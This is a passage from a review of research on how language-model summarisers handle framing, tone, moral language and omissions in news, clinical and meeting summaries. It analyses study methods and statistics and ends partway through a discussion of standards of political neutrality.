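Entman uses Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to illustrate framing, so the terms overlap. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of frame that political scientists distinguish. *Equivalency frames* put the same facts in positive or negative terms, as in the disease problem, while *emphasis frames* change which considerations seem to matter. Summarising a news article mostly involves emphasis frames, because the model has to choose which facts to keep.

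Tone is a poor substitute for framing, although Alessa and colleagues measured framing by changes in tone. Entman had already criticised researchers for adding up positive and negative statements as if all were equally influential. Khatiwada and colleagues give the example of a protest report that is negative in tone but supports the protesters. They also varied tone and one-sidedness separately in news articles and showed the versions to about 180 people, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. According to the abstract, extreme tone made readers trust the articles less and framing had subtler effects, but according to the introduction, tone had little effect and framing mattered more.

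### Counting framed summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 language models with human writers. It used XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary written by a person. The models' summaries came from two earlier studies, neither of which asked for a particular framing. Three model judges labelled 15,499 outputs as "framed" or "not framed".

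A revised version from 2026 checks this jury against 320 expert labels. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.616, but the jury made enough mistakes for Pastorino and Moosavi to correct its counts. If the jury calls a share r of a model's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

calibrated rate = 0.778r + 0.163(1 − r)

The weights estimate how often an expert would call a summary framed, given each verdict. A "framed" verdict counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and a "not framed" verdict as 0.163.

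The calibration formula simplifies to 0.163 + 0.615r, where r is the raw rate, the share of summaries that the jury called framed. The calibrated rate therefore ranges from 16.3 per cent, when the jury calls no summaries framed, to 77.8 per cent, when it calls all of them framed. The formula also shrinks every difference between raw rates to about 62 per cent of its original size. The human summaries had calibrated rates of about 53 per cent in politics and 31 per cent in health, a gap of 22 points. Solving for r gives raw rates of about 60 and 24 per cent, a gap of 36 points.

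Using the same weights for every topic is also a problem, because a "framed" verdict is more likely to be right where framing is common. Suppose a jury catches 78 per cent of framed texts and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the others. If 600 of 1,000 political summaries are framed, it flags 468 correctly and 64 wrongly, so 88 per cent of its "framed" verdicts are right. If only 150 of 1,000 health summaries are framed, it flags 117 correctly and 136 wrongly, so only 46 per cent are right. A single weight of 0.778 would then understate framing in politics and overstate it in health. The calibration also can't change the order of the models, so if the jury flags machine-written text more readily than human text, that bias remains.

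Models with no further training on news summaries had higher framing rates than the human writers on all six topics. Both had their highest rates on politics, and their rates on business and crime were also high. The human writers had their lowest rate on health and science, but the models still framed some of those stories.

One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the labels. The human summary of a story about basking sharks said that tagging them had given scientists "valuable insights" into their behaviour. GPT-3 wrote that several sharks arriving in Scottish waters during three summers "were tagged". Pastorino and Moosavi treat the human sentence as unframed and GPT-3's as framed, because GPT-3's presents tagging as potentially dangerous for the sharks. One could easily argue the reverse, since the human sentence praises the research and GPT-3's only reports it. *Computational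 frame analysis revisited*, a 2025 comparison of methods, found that human coders consistently did better than language models at identifying frames in news.

The human baseline also depends on the news source and the definition of framing. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) rates 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets on a five-level scale. The top two levels cover suspense, threat and combinations of several devices. Health had the largest share of headlines at those levels, 25.2 per cent, but the lowest human rate in the BBC data. By outlet, the share ranged from 6.8 per cent at the state news agency Xinhua to 17.2 per cent at Jingchu Net. A model's summaries might therefore seem heavily framed compared with BBC summaries but restrained compared with some of these headlines.

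### Model size and fine-tuning

In the 2025 version of the study, large models such as GPT, Llama and Claude produced more framed text than small ones such as BART and T5. Within a family, however, larger models tended to produce less, with a correlation of −0.44 between size and framing rate. These results look contradictory, but invented figures show how both can hold:

| | Smaller member | Larger member |
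|---|---|---|
| Family A (0.2 and 0.8 billion parameters) | 38% framed | 32% framed |
| Family B (7 and 70 billion parameters) | 62% framed | 54% framed |

Family B's models are larger than family A's and show more framing, but within each family, framing decreases as size increases. Something other than size must therefore explain the difference between families, such as their training data or how their developers trained them to answer.

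Fine-tuning is one possible explanation. Several of the BART and T5 versions were fine-tuned on XSum itself, so they had learned to imitate the BBC's summaries. Models fine-tuned on XSum had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the others (95 per cent confidence interval). The later calibration would reduce this gap to about 5 to 12 points. Pastorino and Moosavi conclude that large-scale pretraining amplifies framing, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from those of fine-tuning and model family.

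Length may also matter, because a longer text gives the jury more chances to find a frame. Framed texts averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for unframed texts, although the correlation was weak (0.19). Those averages are implausibly high for one-sentence summaries. They may be character counts, or some of the models may have written far more than one sentence.

The study tested old models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer work also doesn't show a simple effect of model size. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on summarising several news articles with different political leanings and found that medium-sized models often treated the different sides more fairly than larger ones.

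### What current summarisers do to tone

The largest recent measurement is of products that people actually use. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. That produced 41,331 summaries. The researchers labelled articles and summaries separately and counted how often the label changed:

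| | Articles with the emotion: summary has less | Articles without it: summary adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Edge's summaries toned down 73 per cent of the angry articles, Chrome's 53 per cent and Comet's 42 per cent. The summaries also tended to be less politically slanted than the articles.

The two columns have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. If a share p of articles express fear, the summaries that lose fear outnumber those that gain it only when

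0.212p > 0.117(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 36 per cent. Among 1,000 articles of which 200 expressed fear, about 42 would lose some and 94 would gain some. Xia and colleagues did find significantly less fear in the summaries overall, but the two percentages alone don't establish it.

A shorter text also has less room to express anger, and some articles may have been labelled angry because of a single quotation that a short summary would drop. The study doesn't include summaries by journalists, which would show how much of the change comes from summarising itself rather than from the model.

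Fear may be harder to remove than anger because it often comes from the event, such as a flood, rather than the wording. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down news on purpose. It replaced words such as "outrage" with plainer ones, and the average anger score fell from 0.34 to 0.24, but fear hardly changed. The average joy score rose from 0.37 to at least 0.42, though the system hadn't made the news more joyful. The classifier's six emotion scores must add up to 1, so when anger falls, at least one other score must rise.

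### Keeping the moral language

A summary that leaves out an article's anger can also leave out what the article was about. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of a report that quotes campaign groups condemning an American climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but wouldn't show how strongly they objected.

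The researchers worked with 400 news articles in which human annotators had marked the morally loaded words. They generated summaries of up to 200 words for 60 of these articles, using five different prompts. The first prompt asked only for a summary, and the second asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The third had the model list the moral words before summarising. The last two gave the model a list of moral words, either from the annotators or from a classifier trained on their annotations.

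Llama-3-70B did best on automatic tests of summary quality, so the human evaluation used its summaries. Sixty-two crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication researchers rated whole summaries of 24 of the articles. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Moral words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
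|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve the moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words first | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Use the annotators' list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Use the classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

The articles contained about 19 moral words each, so an ordinary summary kept fewer than a third of them. Supplying a list raised the crowd's ratings by only about a quarter of a point. The experts saw a larger difference and rated ordinary summaries significantly lower than all the others. Their ratings covered only 24 articles, which wasn't enough to tell the other four methods apart.

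The number of moral words a summary keeps is a poor measure of whether it preserves the article's frame. Summaries written using the annotators' list kept the most moral words but didn't receive the highest ratings, perhaps because the list typically had about 21 words and including them left less room for more important points. Across articles, the number of moral words kept had no significant correlation with the crowd's ratings.

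The experts' written reasons for preferring one summary to another also show that asking a model for moral framing can lead it to add framing of its own. Of their comments on ordinary summaries, 58 per cent were about lost framing and only 3 per cent about added framing. When the model listed the moral words itself, lost framing fell to 21 per cent of comments, but added framing rose to 23 per cent. One summary called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign", a judgement that wasn't in the article. When the list came from the classifier, both figures were 2 per cent.

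Quoted speech made up 9 per cent of the articles' text but contained 16 per cent of their moral words. The summaries also had fewer quotations than the articles, which averaged 4.3, compared with 1.2 in ordinary summaries and between 3.3 and 4.0 in summaries with a list. More quotations don't necessarily mean better quoting, since one summary took "regrettable" and "negative" out of a longer statement and presented them as separate quotes.

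### Preserve the frame or remove it?

These studies disagree about what a good summary is. *NeuS* (2022) has models combine articles from different political sides into one summary without framing bias. Its reference summaries are roundups written by experts for AllSides, a website that shows coverage from different sides together. *P³SUM* (2023) treats any change in the author's perspective as a failure, so it would count a neutral summary of a left-wing article as an error, even though that summary would meet the goal of *NeuS*. It labels the stance of a text −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right, then checks whether the summary has the same label as the article and how far its stance has moved.

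| Article | Summary | If summaries should preserve frames | If summaries should remove frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed | Same frame | Correct | Error |
| Framed | No frame | Error | Correct |
| Framed | Different frame | Error | Error |
| Not framed | New frame | Error | Error |

*Frame In, Frame Out* doesn't fit either standard well, because it compares the framing in a model's summaries with the framing in human ones, not with the framing in the articles. A high rate of framing could mean that the model adds frames or that it keeps those already in the articles. If the user asked for a faithful summary, only adding frames is a distortion.

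The same change in a summary can count as an improvement or a fault, depending on the standard used. Xia and colleagues count a reduction in anger as a change in the "desirable direction". Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, call the loss of emotion in summaries "The Neutrality Trap" and try to reverse it. They found that training two small models on human preferences cut the variance of their summaries' sentiment scores by 30 to 40 per cent, so the summaries clustered more closely around a neutral tone.

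Their explanation for this is less convincing. They attribute it mainly to a penalty that discourages the model from straying too far from its earlier version. That version wrote the more emotional summaries, with a variance of 0.210, so a stronger penalty should have kept the variance near that figure. Instead, the variance fell from 0.184 with the weakest penalty to 0.073 with the strongest.

The case for preserving framing and tone is strongest when someone asks for a summary of one particular article. Readers will take the summary as an account of that article, so making a furious editorial sound calm misinforms them. Weakening a quoted accusation is worse than dropping a reporter's own adjective, because the strength of the accusation is one of the facts the article reports.

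The case for removing frames is stronger when a summary combines several outlets or when people read it to learn about the event. Liscio and colleagues accept that preserving moral language can also preserve stereotypes and polarising stories. They suggest showing readers a neutral summary alongside one that keeps the framing.

A flat tone doesn't guarantee a neutral frame. Entman argues that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers with one dominant interpretation, because scattered facts from the other side don't form a competing frame. On that view, a balanced summary must make at least two interpretations equally easy to notice. Xia and colleagues' measures of emotion and slant can't show whether the browsers did that.

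A prompt can ask for a faithful summary or a centrist one, but checking the result is difficult. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for both kinds of summary of 1,000 articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. A judge labelled 89 to 97 per cent of the centrist summaries as centrist, but gave the faithful ones the same label as their article only 38 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent that would result from labelling every summary centrist. These low scores may reflect problems with the labels and the judge more than a loss of perspective in the summaries, because when the nine models labelled a larger set of full articles, even the best matched the reference labels only 48 per cent of the time.

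Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether models could undo a known frame. One model rewrote 60 news articles to favour or disfavour someone, without changing the facts, and recorded every edit. It changed either the evaluative words, the grammar that shows who is acting, or the order of information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then had to identify the framing and write a minimally framed version. Liu's measure is

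reversal rate = recorded edits undone / all recorded edits

The three models undid only 4.4 to 6.8 per cent of the edits, while scoring about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving facts. Even when they had correctly identified the kind and direction of the framing, they undid only 75 of 1,052 edits, or 7.1 per cent. They had the least success with changes in the order of information, undoing 1.2 to 3.8 per cent of them.

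The reversal rate probably understates how well models can neutralise a text. The reordered article doesn't show the original order, so a model given only that article might produce a fair version whose order differs from both. The original articles may not have been neutral either, since ordinary news has frames of its own. Kimi reported framing in 75 per cent of the unaltered articles, Qwen in 25 per cent and DeepSeek in 17 per cent. Liu counts all of these reports as false alarms, but some may have been correct.

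## Omission and uneven coverage of a source

Framing depends partly on which facts are included, so a summary can favour one interpretation just by leaving something out. Omissions are harder to measure than false statements. A reader can check a doubtful sentence against the source, but to find an important omission they have to go through the whole source and judge whether the summary needed each missing fact, when most facts can be left out of a summary without harm.

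Even people who are looking for omissions miss many of them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare medical summaries with their sources and highlight important content missing from the summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50 per cent of the omissions that GPT-5 had listed, and each review took about 11 minutes. They may have left some of the others unmarked because they disagreed with GPT-5 about what was important.

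### Salience and coverage

An omission is a fact that is salient but not covered. A fact is salient if it belongs in the output, given the output's purpose, and it is covered if the output contains it in any wording.

Some facts matter more than others, so salience can also be a weight. If fact i has weight w_i, and c_i is 1 when the output covers it and 0 when it doesn't, then

importance-weighted recall = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

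Take an invented hospital stay and two summaries of it:

| Fact | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had pneumonia | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The patient must take a new blood thinner | 5 | Yes | No |
| The patient needs a chest scan in six weeks | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The patient had a mild headache on the second night | 1 | No | Yes |
| The patient changed wards on the third day | 1 | No | Yes |

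If every fact counts equally, summary A covers 3/5 of the facts (60 per cent) and summary B covers 4/5 (80 per cent). With the weights, A scores 14/16 (88 per cent) and B scores 11/16 (69 per cent). Weighting reverses the ranking, so the quality of the score depends on how well the weights are chosen.

Even with good weights, the measure makes sense only for summaries of similar length, because a summary that copied the whole record would score 100 per cent. A high score can also hide a dangerous omission in a long record. If the record has 50 facts of weight 5, leaving out the blood thinner would lower the score by only two points.

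### Human summaries as the standard

One way to decide which parts of a source are important is to compare it with a human-written summary. For five sets of medical texts, Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label each source sentence as important or not, based on the human summary. GPT-5 also checked whether a summary by Llama 3.3 70B covered each source sentence, and whether the source supported each sentence of that summary.

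| Texts | Source sentences per text | Source length / summary length | Important source sentences missing | Unsupported summary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Consultations | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% | 4.4% |
| Discharge records | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% | 8.5% |

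The fourth column gives the share of source sentences missing from the summary. This share rises steeply when the summary is much shorter than the source, while the share of unsupported sentences changes little.

The figure for discharge records is hard to take literally. It amounts to about 219 missing sentences per record, but the summaries averaged 36 sentences, too few to state 219 separate facts. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, which explains part of the gap. But the importance labels also seem too generous, because each sentence was labeled without considering how many others would need to fit in the same summary.

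Bedi and colleagues used these labels to set up a tool that flags likely errors for a clinician to review. They wanted it to leave no more than 15 per cent of omissions unflagged, on average, and to miss unsupported sentences in no more than 15 per cent of documents. It met the target for unsupported sentences by flagging 8 to 24 per cent of each summary. It had to flag 62 to 72 per cent of the source to meet the target for omissions in the three sets with the longest sources, which would not save a clinician much time.

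The tool was more useful in the experiment with clinicians, which used shorter consultations as well as hospital notes. Together, the clinicians and the flags caught 79 per cent of the listed omissions, with no increase in review time. Most of that gain came from the flags. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50 to 60 per cent, which could be due to chance.

A human summary also reflects one person's idea of what matters. When two clinicians labelled the same consultations, the tool missed 6.7 per cent of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0 per cent according to the other's.

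### Ratings by experts

Experts can also rate the importance of each missing fact directly. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues tested seven commercial products that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Actors performed eight consultations. The researchers compared each note with a transcript and counted the clinical details that were missing, the details that contradicted the recording and the statements that had no basis in it. Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and their average rating became the error's weight, w.

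The researchers added up the weights in two ways. One score uses w itself, so a fatal error counts as much as two and a half negligible ones, which have a weight of 2. The other uses

e^w − e

which makes a fatal error count as much as 31 negligible ones. No experiment can show which is right, because the choice expresses how many small gaps a doctor would accept to avoid one serious one.

Omissions made up 83.8 per cent of all errors and inventions 7.8 per cent. Doctors gave a weight of at least 4 to only 5.3 per cent of the omissions, compared with 18.8 per cent of the inventions, so an unweighted count of omissions would consist mostly of minor ones. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60 per cent of the errors weighted 4 or more, and a count of inventions alone would miss most of these serious errors.

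The researchers first listed every omission and then judged whether each one mattered, so their raw count includes details that a good note would leave out. Listing every omission is practical for a seven-minute consultation, but not for a hospital record with hundreds of sentences.

### Learning from past summaries

Doctors have summarised patients' stays for decades, so hospitals have records of millions of decisions about which details are important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict those decisions. They used 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, along with the section of each discharge summary in which a doctor recounted the stay.

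GPT-5-mini compared each sentence in the notes with the doctor's summary and gave it one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supports nothing in the summary | 63.5% |
| 1 | Supports a statement in the summary but adds a detail, such as a value or a time | 30.5% |
| 2 | States the same fact as the summary | 5.9% |

Suppose the doctor's summary attributes a patient's symptoms to a lung infection. A note suggesting this cause would score 2, a note that the patient had been short of breath for three days would score 1, and a routine remark that everything else was normal would score 0.

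The researchers trained OmitEHR to tell sentences labelled 1 or 2 from those labelled 0, using each sentence's wording, its place in the record, how often it recurs and the sentences around it. A new patient has no doctor's summary yet, so OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes by predicted salience and passes the top 100 to a language model, which checks whether the machine-written summary covers them. Sentences that the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

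Lin and colleagues tested the ranking on 750 other admissions. Recall at 100 is the share of an admission's salient sentences that appear among the top 100:

| Ranking method | Salient = labels 1 and 2 | Salient = label 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the record | 31.3% | 36.6% |
| Classifier based on vocabulary | 47.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.9% | 57.7% |
| OmitEHR | 52.2% | 78.5% |

The budget of 100 sentences limits recall, which was 52 per cent. The test admissions had an average of 219 sentences with label 1 or 2, and for a record with that many, even a perfect ranking could fit only 46 per cent of them into the top 100. Average recall can be higher than this because shorter records raise it. With a budget of 400 sentences, recall was 91.9 per cent, but that would mean checking most of the average record, which had about 595 sentences.

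The second column is more informative, because an average admission had only 34 sentences with label 2. OmitEHR leads there partly because the researchers retrained it for the narrower target and seem to have reused GPT-5-mini's original scores. OmitEHR also did better on a small sample labelled by clinicians, for which the researchers did give GPT-5-mini a new prompt. With the broader target, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than OmitEHR on the clinicians' labels, but the difference could be due to chance.

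The labels are uncertain. Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.65), but GPT-5-mini's labels agreed less well with theirs (0.45 and 0.41).

In the most direct test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 admissions, and two pipelines ranked candidate omissions, one using OmitEHR to judge salience and the other using GPT-5-mini. Two clinicians reviewed each pipeline's top ten candidates for each summary, without knowing which pipeline had produced them.

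| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

OmitEHR found, in 24 of the 25 summaries, at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, while GPT-5-mini did so in 12. OmitEHR also cost less, at $0.13 per summary against $0.26, because it used a small trained model to judge every sentence.

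These percentages measure precision, the share of candidates that were real omissions. They don't measure recall, the share of all real omissions that OmitEHR found, because that would have required clinicians to read every record in full. Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made the candidate seem more important. The researchers didn't include any sentences that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

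When clinicians rejected a candidate, it was usually because it wasn't important enough. Judging importance therefore remains the harder part of the problem, even for a model trained on thousands of doctors' choices.

What doctors include in a summary may differ from what they should include. If they habitually leave out a patient's living conditions, a model trained on their summaries will learn to treat living conditions as unimportant, and it won't flag a summary that omits them.

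### Omissions and inventions in clinical use

Other clinical studies report both omissions and inventions, but count them in different units. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians annotate 450 generated notes (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). Williams, Bains and colleagues counted the GPT-4 summaries that contained at least one error (*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 2025). Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians who tried a summarising tool on recent patient records (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026).

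| Material | Unit | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 notes on acted consultations | Share of all errors | 83.8% | 7.8% |
| 450 generated notes | Share of sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| 100 emergency summaries | Share of summaries with at least one | 47% | 42% |
| 147 summaries of patient records | Number of comments | 46 | 5 |

As with the answers about news, a whole text is more likely to contain an error than a single statement is, so the second and third rows differ less than they appear to. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47 per cent per sentence would mean that about 36 per cent of 30-sentence notes contained at least one invention.

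Omissions are more common than inventions in all four rows, though by very different margins. The emergency summaries had nearly as many inventions as omissions, partly because the source notes had words blacked out for privacy. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled one of these gaps with a guess, such as "headache". This would happen less often with unredacted notes.

The physicians' comments probably overstate how much current models omit. Their tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was limited to 8,192 tokens, so the notes sometimes didn't all fit. But the tool also left out facts from notes that did fit, including one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. The count covers only what physicians noticed and chose to mention, and missing facts are easier to overlook than false ones.

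Comparisons with doctors' own summaries give conflicting results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, one by GPT-4o and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 5 for the physicians. Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries (6.8 per cent) scored 2 or less, most often because they left out the course of the illness or the plan for managing it. The raters reported no made-up information.

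The raters couldn't see the full patient records, so they couldn't tell when both summaries left out the same fact. They could also have missed a made-up detail that sounded plausible.

Length probably explains some of the difference. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and ranged from 68 to 176, while the physicians' averaged 204 and ranged from 40 to 966. A model that writes about the same amount for every patient will leave out more when the stay was complicated. Draper and colleagues found that the products they tested also wrote notes of similar length for consultations of 5 and 11 minutes.

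In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues found that emergency physicians rated GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries as more complete than those by other physicians, at 3.69 against 3.25 out of 5. But the raters judged both against the notes that GPT-4o had worked from. The physicians who wrote the other summaries had met the patients and may have chosen facts for reasons those notes didn't show.

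### Changing the source to test the summary

Even after someone has decided that a fact is salient, checking whether a summary covers it isn't simple, because the summary can express it in many ways. The usual approach is to search the summary for the fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the source and measures how well the summary still fits it.

The method starts with a source X, a summary S of T tokens and one fact to test. A language model reads the source, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each token of the existing summary. The model doesn't write anything. The average log-likelihood is

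ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(s_t | X, s_1 … s_(t−1))

The next step is to replace the fact with a plausible alternative. In one meeting transcript, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the altered version says "nearly two thirds". The model then scores the same summary again, and the drop is

Δ = ℓ(S | original source) − ℓ(S | altered source)

If the summary includes the figure of three quarters, it should fit the altered source less well than the original, so Δ should be large. If it has only "a large share", it should fit both versions about equally. The omission score is −Δ, so a higher score means the summary is more likely to have left the fact out. The better version averages Δ over up to three replacements.

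Suppose a ten-token summary says that a storm broke three windows. The model gives "three" a probability of 0.8 with the original source and 0.1 with a source that says five windows. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, Δ is (log 0.8 − log 0.1)/10, or 0.21. If the summary says "several" instead, and the probability of that word falls only from 0.30 to 0.25, Δ is 0.02.

Because of the division by T, the same change to "three" in a summary of 100 tokens would give a Δ of only 0.02, as if the fact were missing. A threshold that works for short summaries could therefore fail for long ones.

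Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one omitted the target fact. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored the summaries. AUROC here is the chance that a summary missing its target fact gets a higher omission score than a summary containing it.

| Test | AUROC across the four models |
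|---|---|
| Replace the fact, average of up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Use a replacement that belongs to another pair | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once and subtract the effect of a paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

Among the methods that only search the summary, the best was an entailment test, which scored 0.640. The researchers adapted several of the competing methods themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that the original versions would do equally badly.

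The third and fifth rows are controls for the possibility that any disturbance to the source lowers the summary's likelihood. Mismatched replacements and unrelated deletions both performed close to chance, so the signal comes from the passage that contains the fact. But deleting the fact worked about as well as a single replacement, so inventing a plausible alternative has no clear benefit.

The last row reports a test of whether the signal comes from the meaning of the passage or only from its wording. The researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much the summary's likelihood changed, and subtracted that amount from the effect of changing the fact. AUROC fell to about 0.6, slightly below that of the entailment test.

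A summary's likelihood can fall when a word in the source is replaced by a synonym, which undermines the claim that the method measures whether the summary conveys a fact. Language models give high probabilities to words that have just appeared in the source. If a summary repeats "titanium" and the source no longer contains that word, the likelihood drops even if the new word means the same thing. A summary that paraphrases the fact could then look like an omission. This matters in practice because models paraphrase heavily.

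The adjustment may exaggerate the problem, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another adds noise, which would lower AUROC somewhat in any case. Also, nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases all kept the original meaning. Even so, the results support only the narrower claim that the summary's likelihood depends on a particular passage of the source.

The omissions in the test pairs are also mild. In the researchers' examples, the second summary makes the fact vaguer or swaps it for something similar, such as "several years" for "six years" or "lighter alloy" for "titanium". Leaving out a whole decision might be easier or harder to detect. The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888, and worse on the reasons for decisions, at 0.719. An automatic check found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs hardly changed the results.

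COVERAGE-TRACE doesn't decide which facts to test, so it would need something like OmitEHR to choose them.

### Coverage by position

A model may also leave out a fact because of where it appears in the input. The primacy score used by Alessa and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of position from that of importance, since an opening often contains the main point. A better test is to move the same content to different positions and check whether the model still includes it.

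Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested whether a video's position in a set affects how much of it a model's summary covers. Nine models that accept video wrote a separate summary of each video in sets of two or four short videos. The researchers rotated the order until every video had been in every position, so that differences in importance between videos cancelled out. For most sets, they measured coverage as the share of sentences in a human description that the model's summary covered, as judged by GPT-5.1. For news videos, whose descriptions were very short, they used the share of the description's words that the summary reproduced in matching phrases.

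When Qwen3-VL-8B summarised sets of four videos about household activities, its coverage was:

| Position | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 43.9% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 42.9% |

Xu and colleagues summarise such a curve with two numbers. If C_p is the coverage at position p, then for four videos

directional bias = (−C_1 − C_2/3 + C_3/3 + C_4) / (C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4)

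middle-edge gap = (C_2 + C_3)/2 − (C_1 + C_4)/2

The directional bias, which is negative when earlier videos get better coverage, averaged only −0.4 per cent over the sets because the first and last positions nearly balanced. The gap, which is negative when the middle videos get worse coverage, was −2.6 percentage points. Someone who looked only for a preference for early or late videos would have concluded that order didn't matter.

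The gap was negative in 38 of 54 results across all models and types of video. It was negative in 33 of 42 results for the seven open models, but in only 5 of 12 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap never exceeded five points in either direction. Weaker coverage of the middle is therefore common but small, and the evidence for it in the two proprietary models is weak.

The results for pairs of videos are larger but less consistent. On short household videos, the directional bias was −15 per cent for GPT-5.4 and +18 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four videos, both fell to about 2 per cent. Each setting used only 27 sets of videos, so chance may explain some of the large values.

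A model that describes every video vaguely will show little bias, so low bias isn't always a good sign. When GPT-5.4 covered the second video less well, its summary of that video was often more generic and left out the specific action. For example, it mentioned workers near a plaster machine but not that they were making plaster. A model can show this difference only if it captures the details of the video it covers better.

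Simple remedies had little success. Telling models to give each video equal attention sometimes made coverage more even, but partly by lowering it at the first and last positions. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B for six sentences per video instead of four widened the gap on longer household videos from −2.5 to −4.2 points, so a lack of space wasn't the main cause. Asking InternVL3.5-14B about one video at a time raised coverage at its weakest position by 2.9 points with four videos, but lowered it by 4.1 points with two.

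Position also matters in text. Earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that models favour the opening of news articles and make poorer use of information in the middle of long inputs. The rotation test would suit a bundle of separate reports or patient notes. It is harder to apply to a single long document, because moving a chapter can make the text incoherent, which might itself worsen a model's performance.

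Favouring sentences from a particular position in a hospital record would be a poor way to select facts for a summary. Lin and colleagues found that a sentence's position barely predicted whether the doctor's summary reflected it (AUROC 0.537).

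## One-sided or missing content on political subjects

Researchers who want to measure one-sidedness in answers to political questions have to decide what neutrality means and then build their own reference. Clinicians can check the summary of a hospital stay against the patient's record, but no agreed text lists what a balanced answer must contain on a question such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre.

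### Three standards of neutrality

Suppose 18 of 20 studies of such charges found that traffic fell. Suppose also that residents disagree about whether a charge is fair to low-paid people who drive to work.

One standard is to give supporters and opponents equal space. This is easy to check, and neither the model nor the company that trained it has to decide who is right. But it can make two studies on one side look as strong as 18 on the other, and someone still has to decide which views count as sides. An answer that covers only supporters and opponents leaves out residents who would rather have free buses.

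Another standard is to give each position space in proportion to the evidence for it. This works well for things studies can measure, such as a policy's effect on traffic, but studies can't settle whether the policy is fair. Someone also has to weigh the evidence, and people who distrust that person's judgement will distrust the answer.

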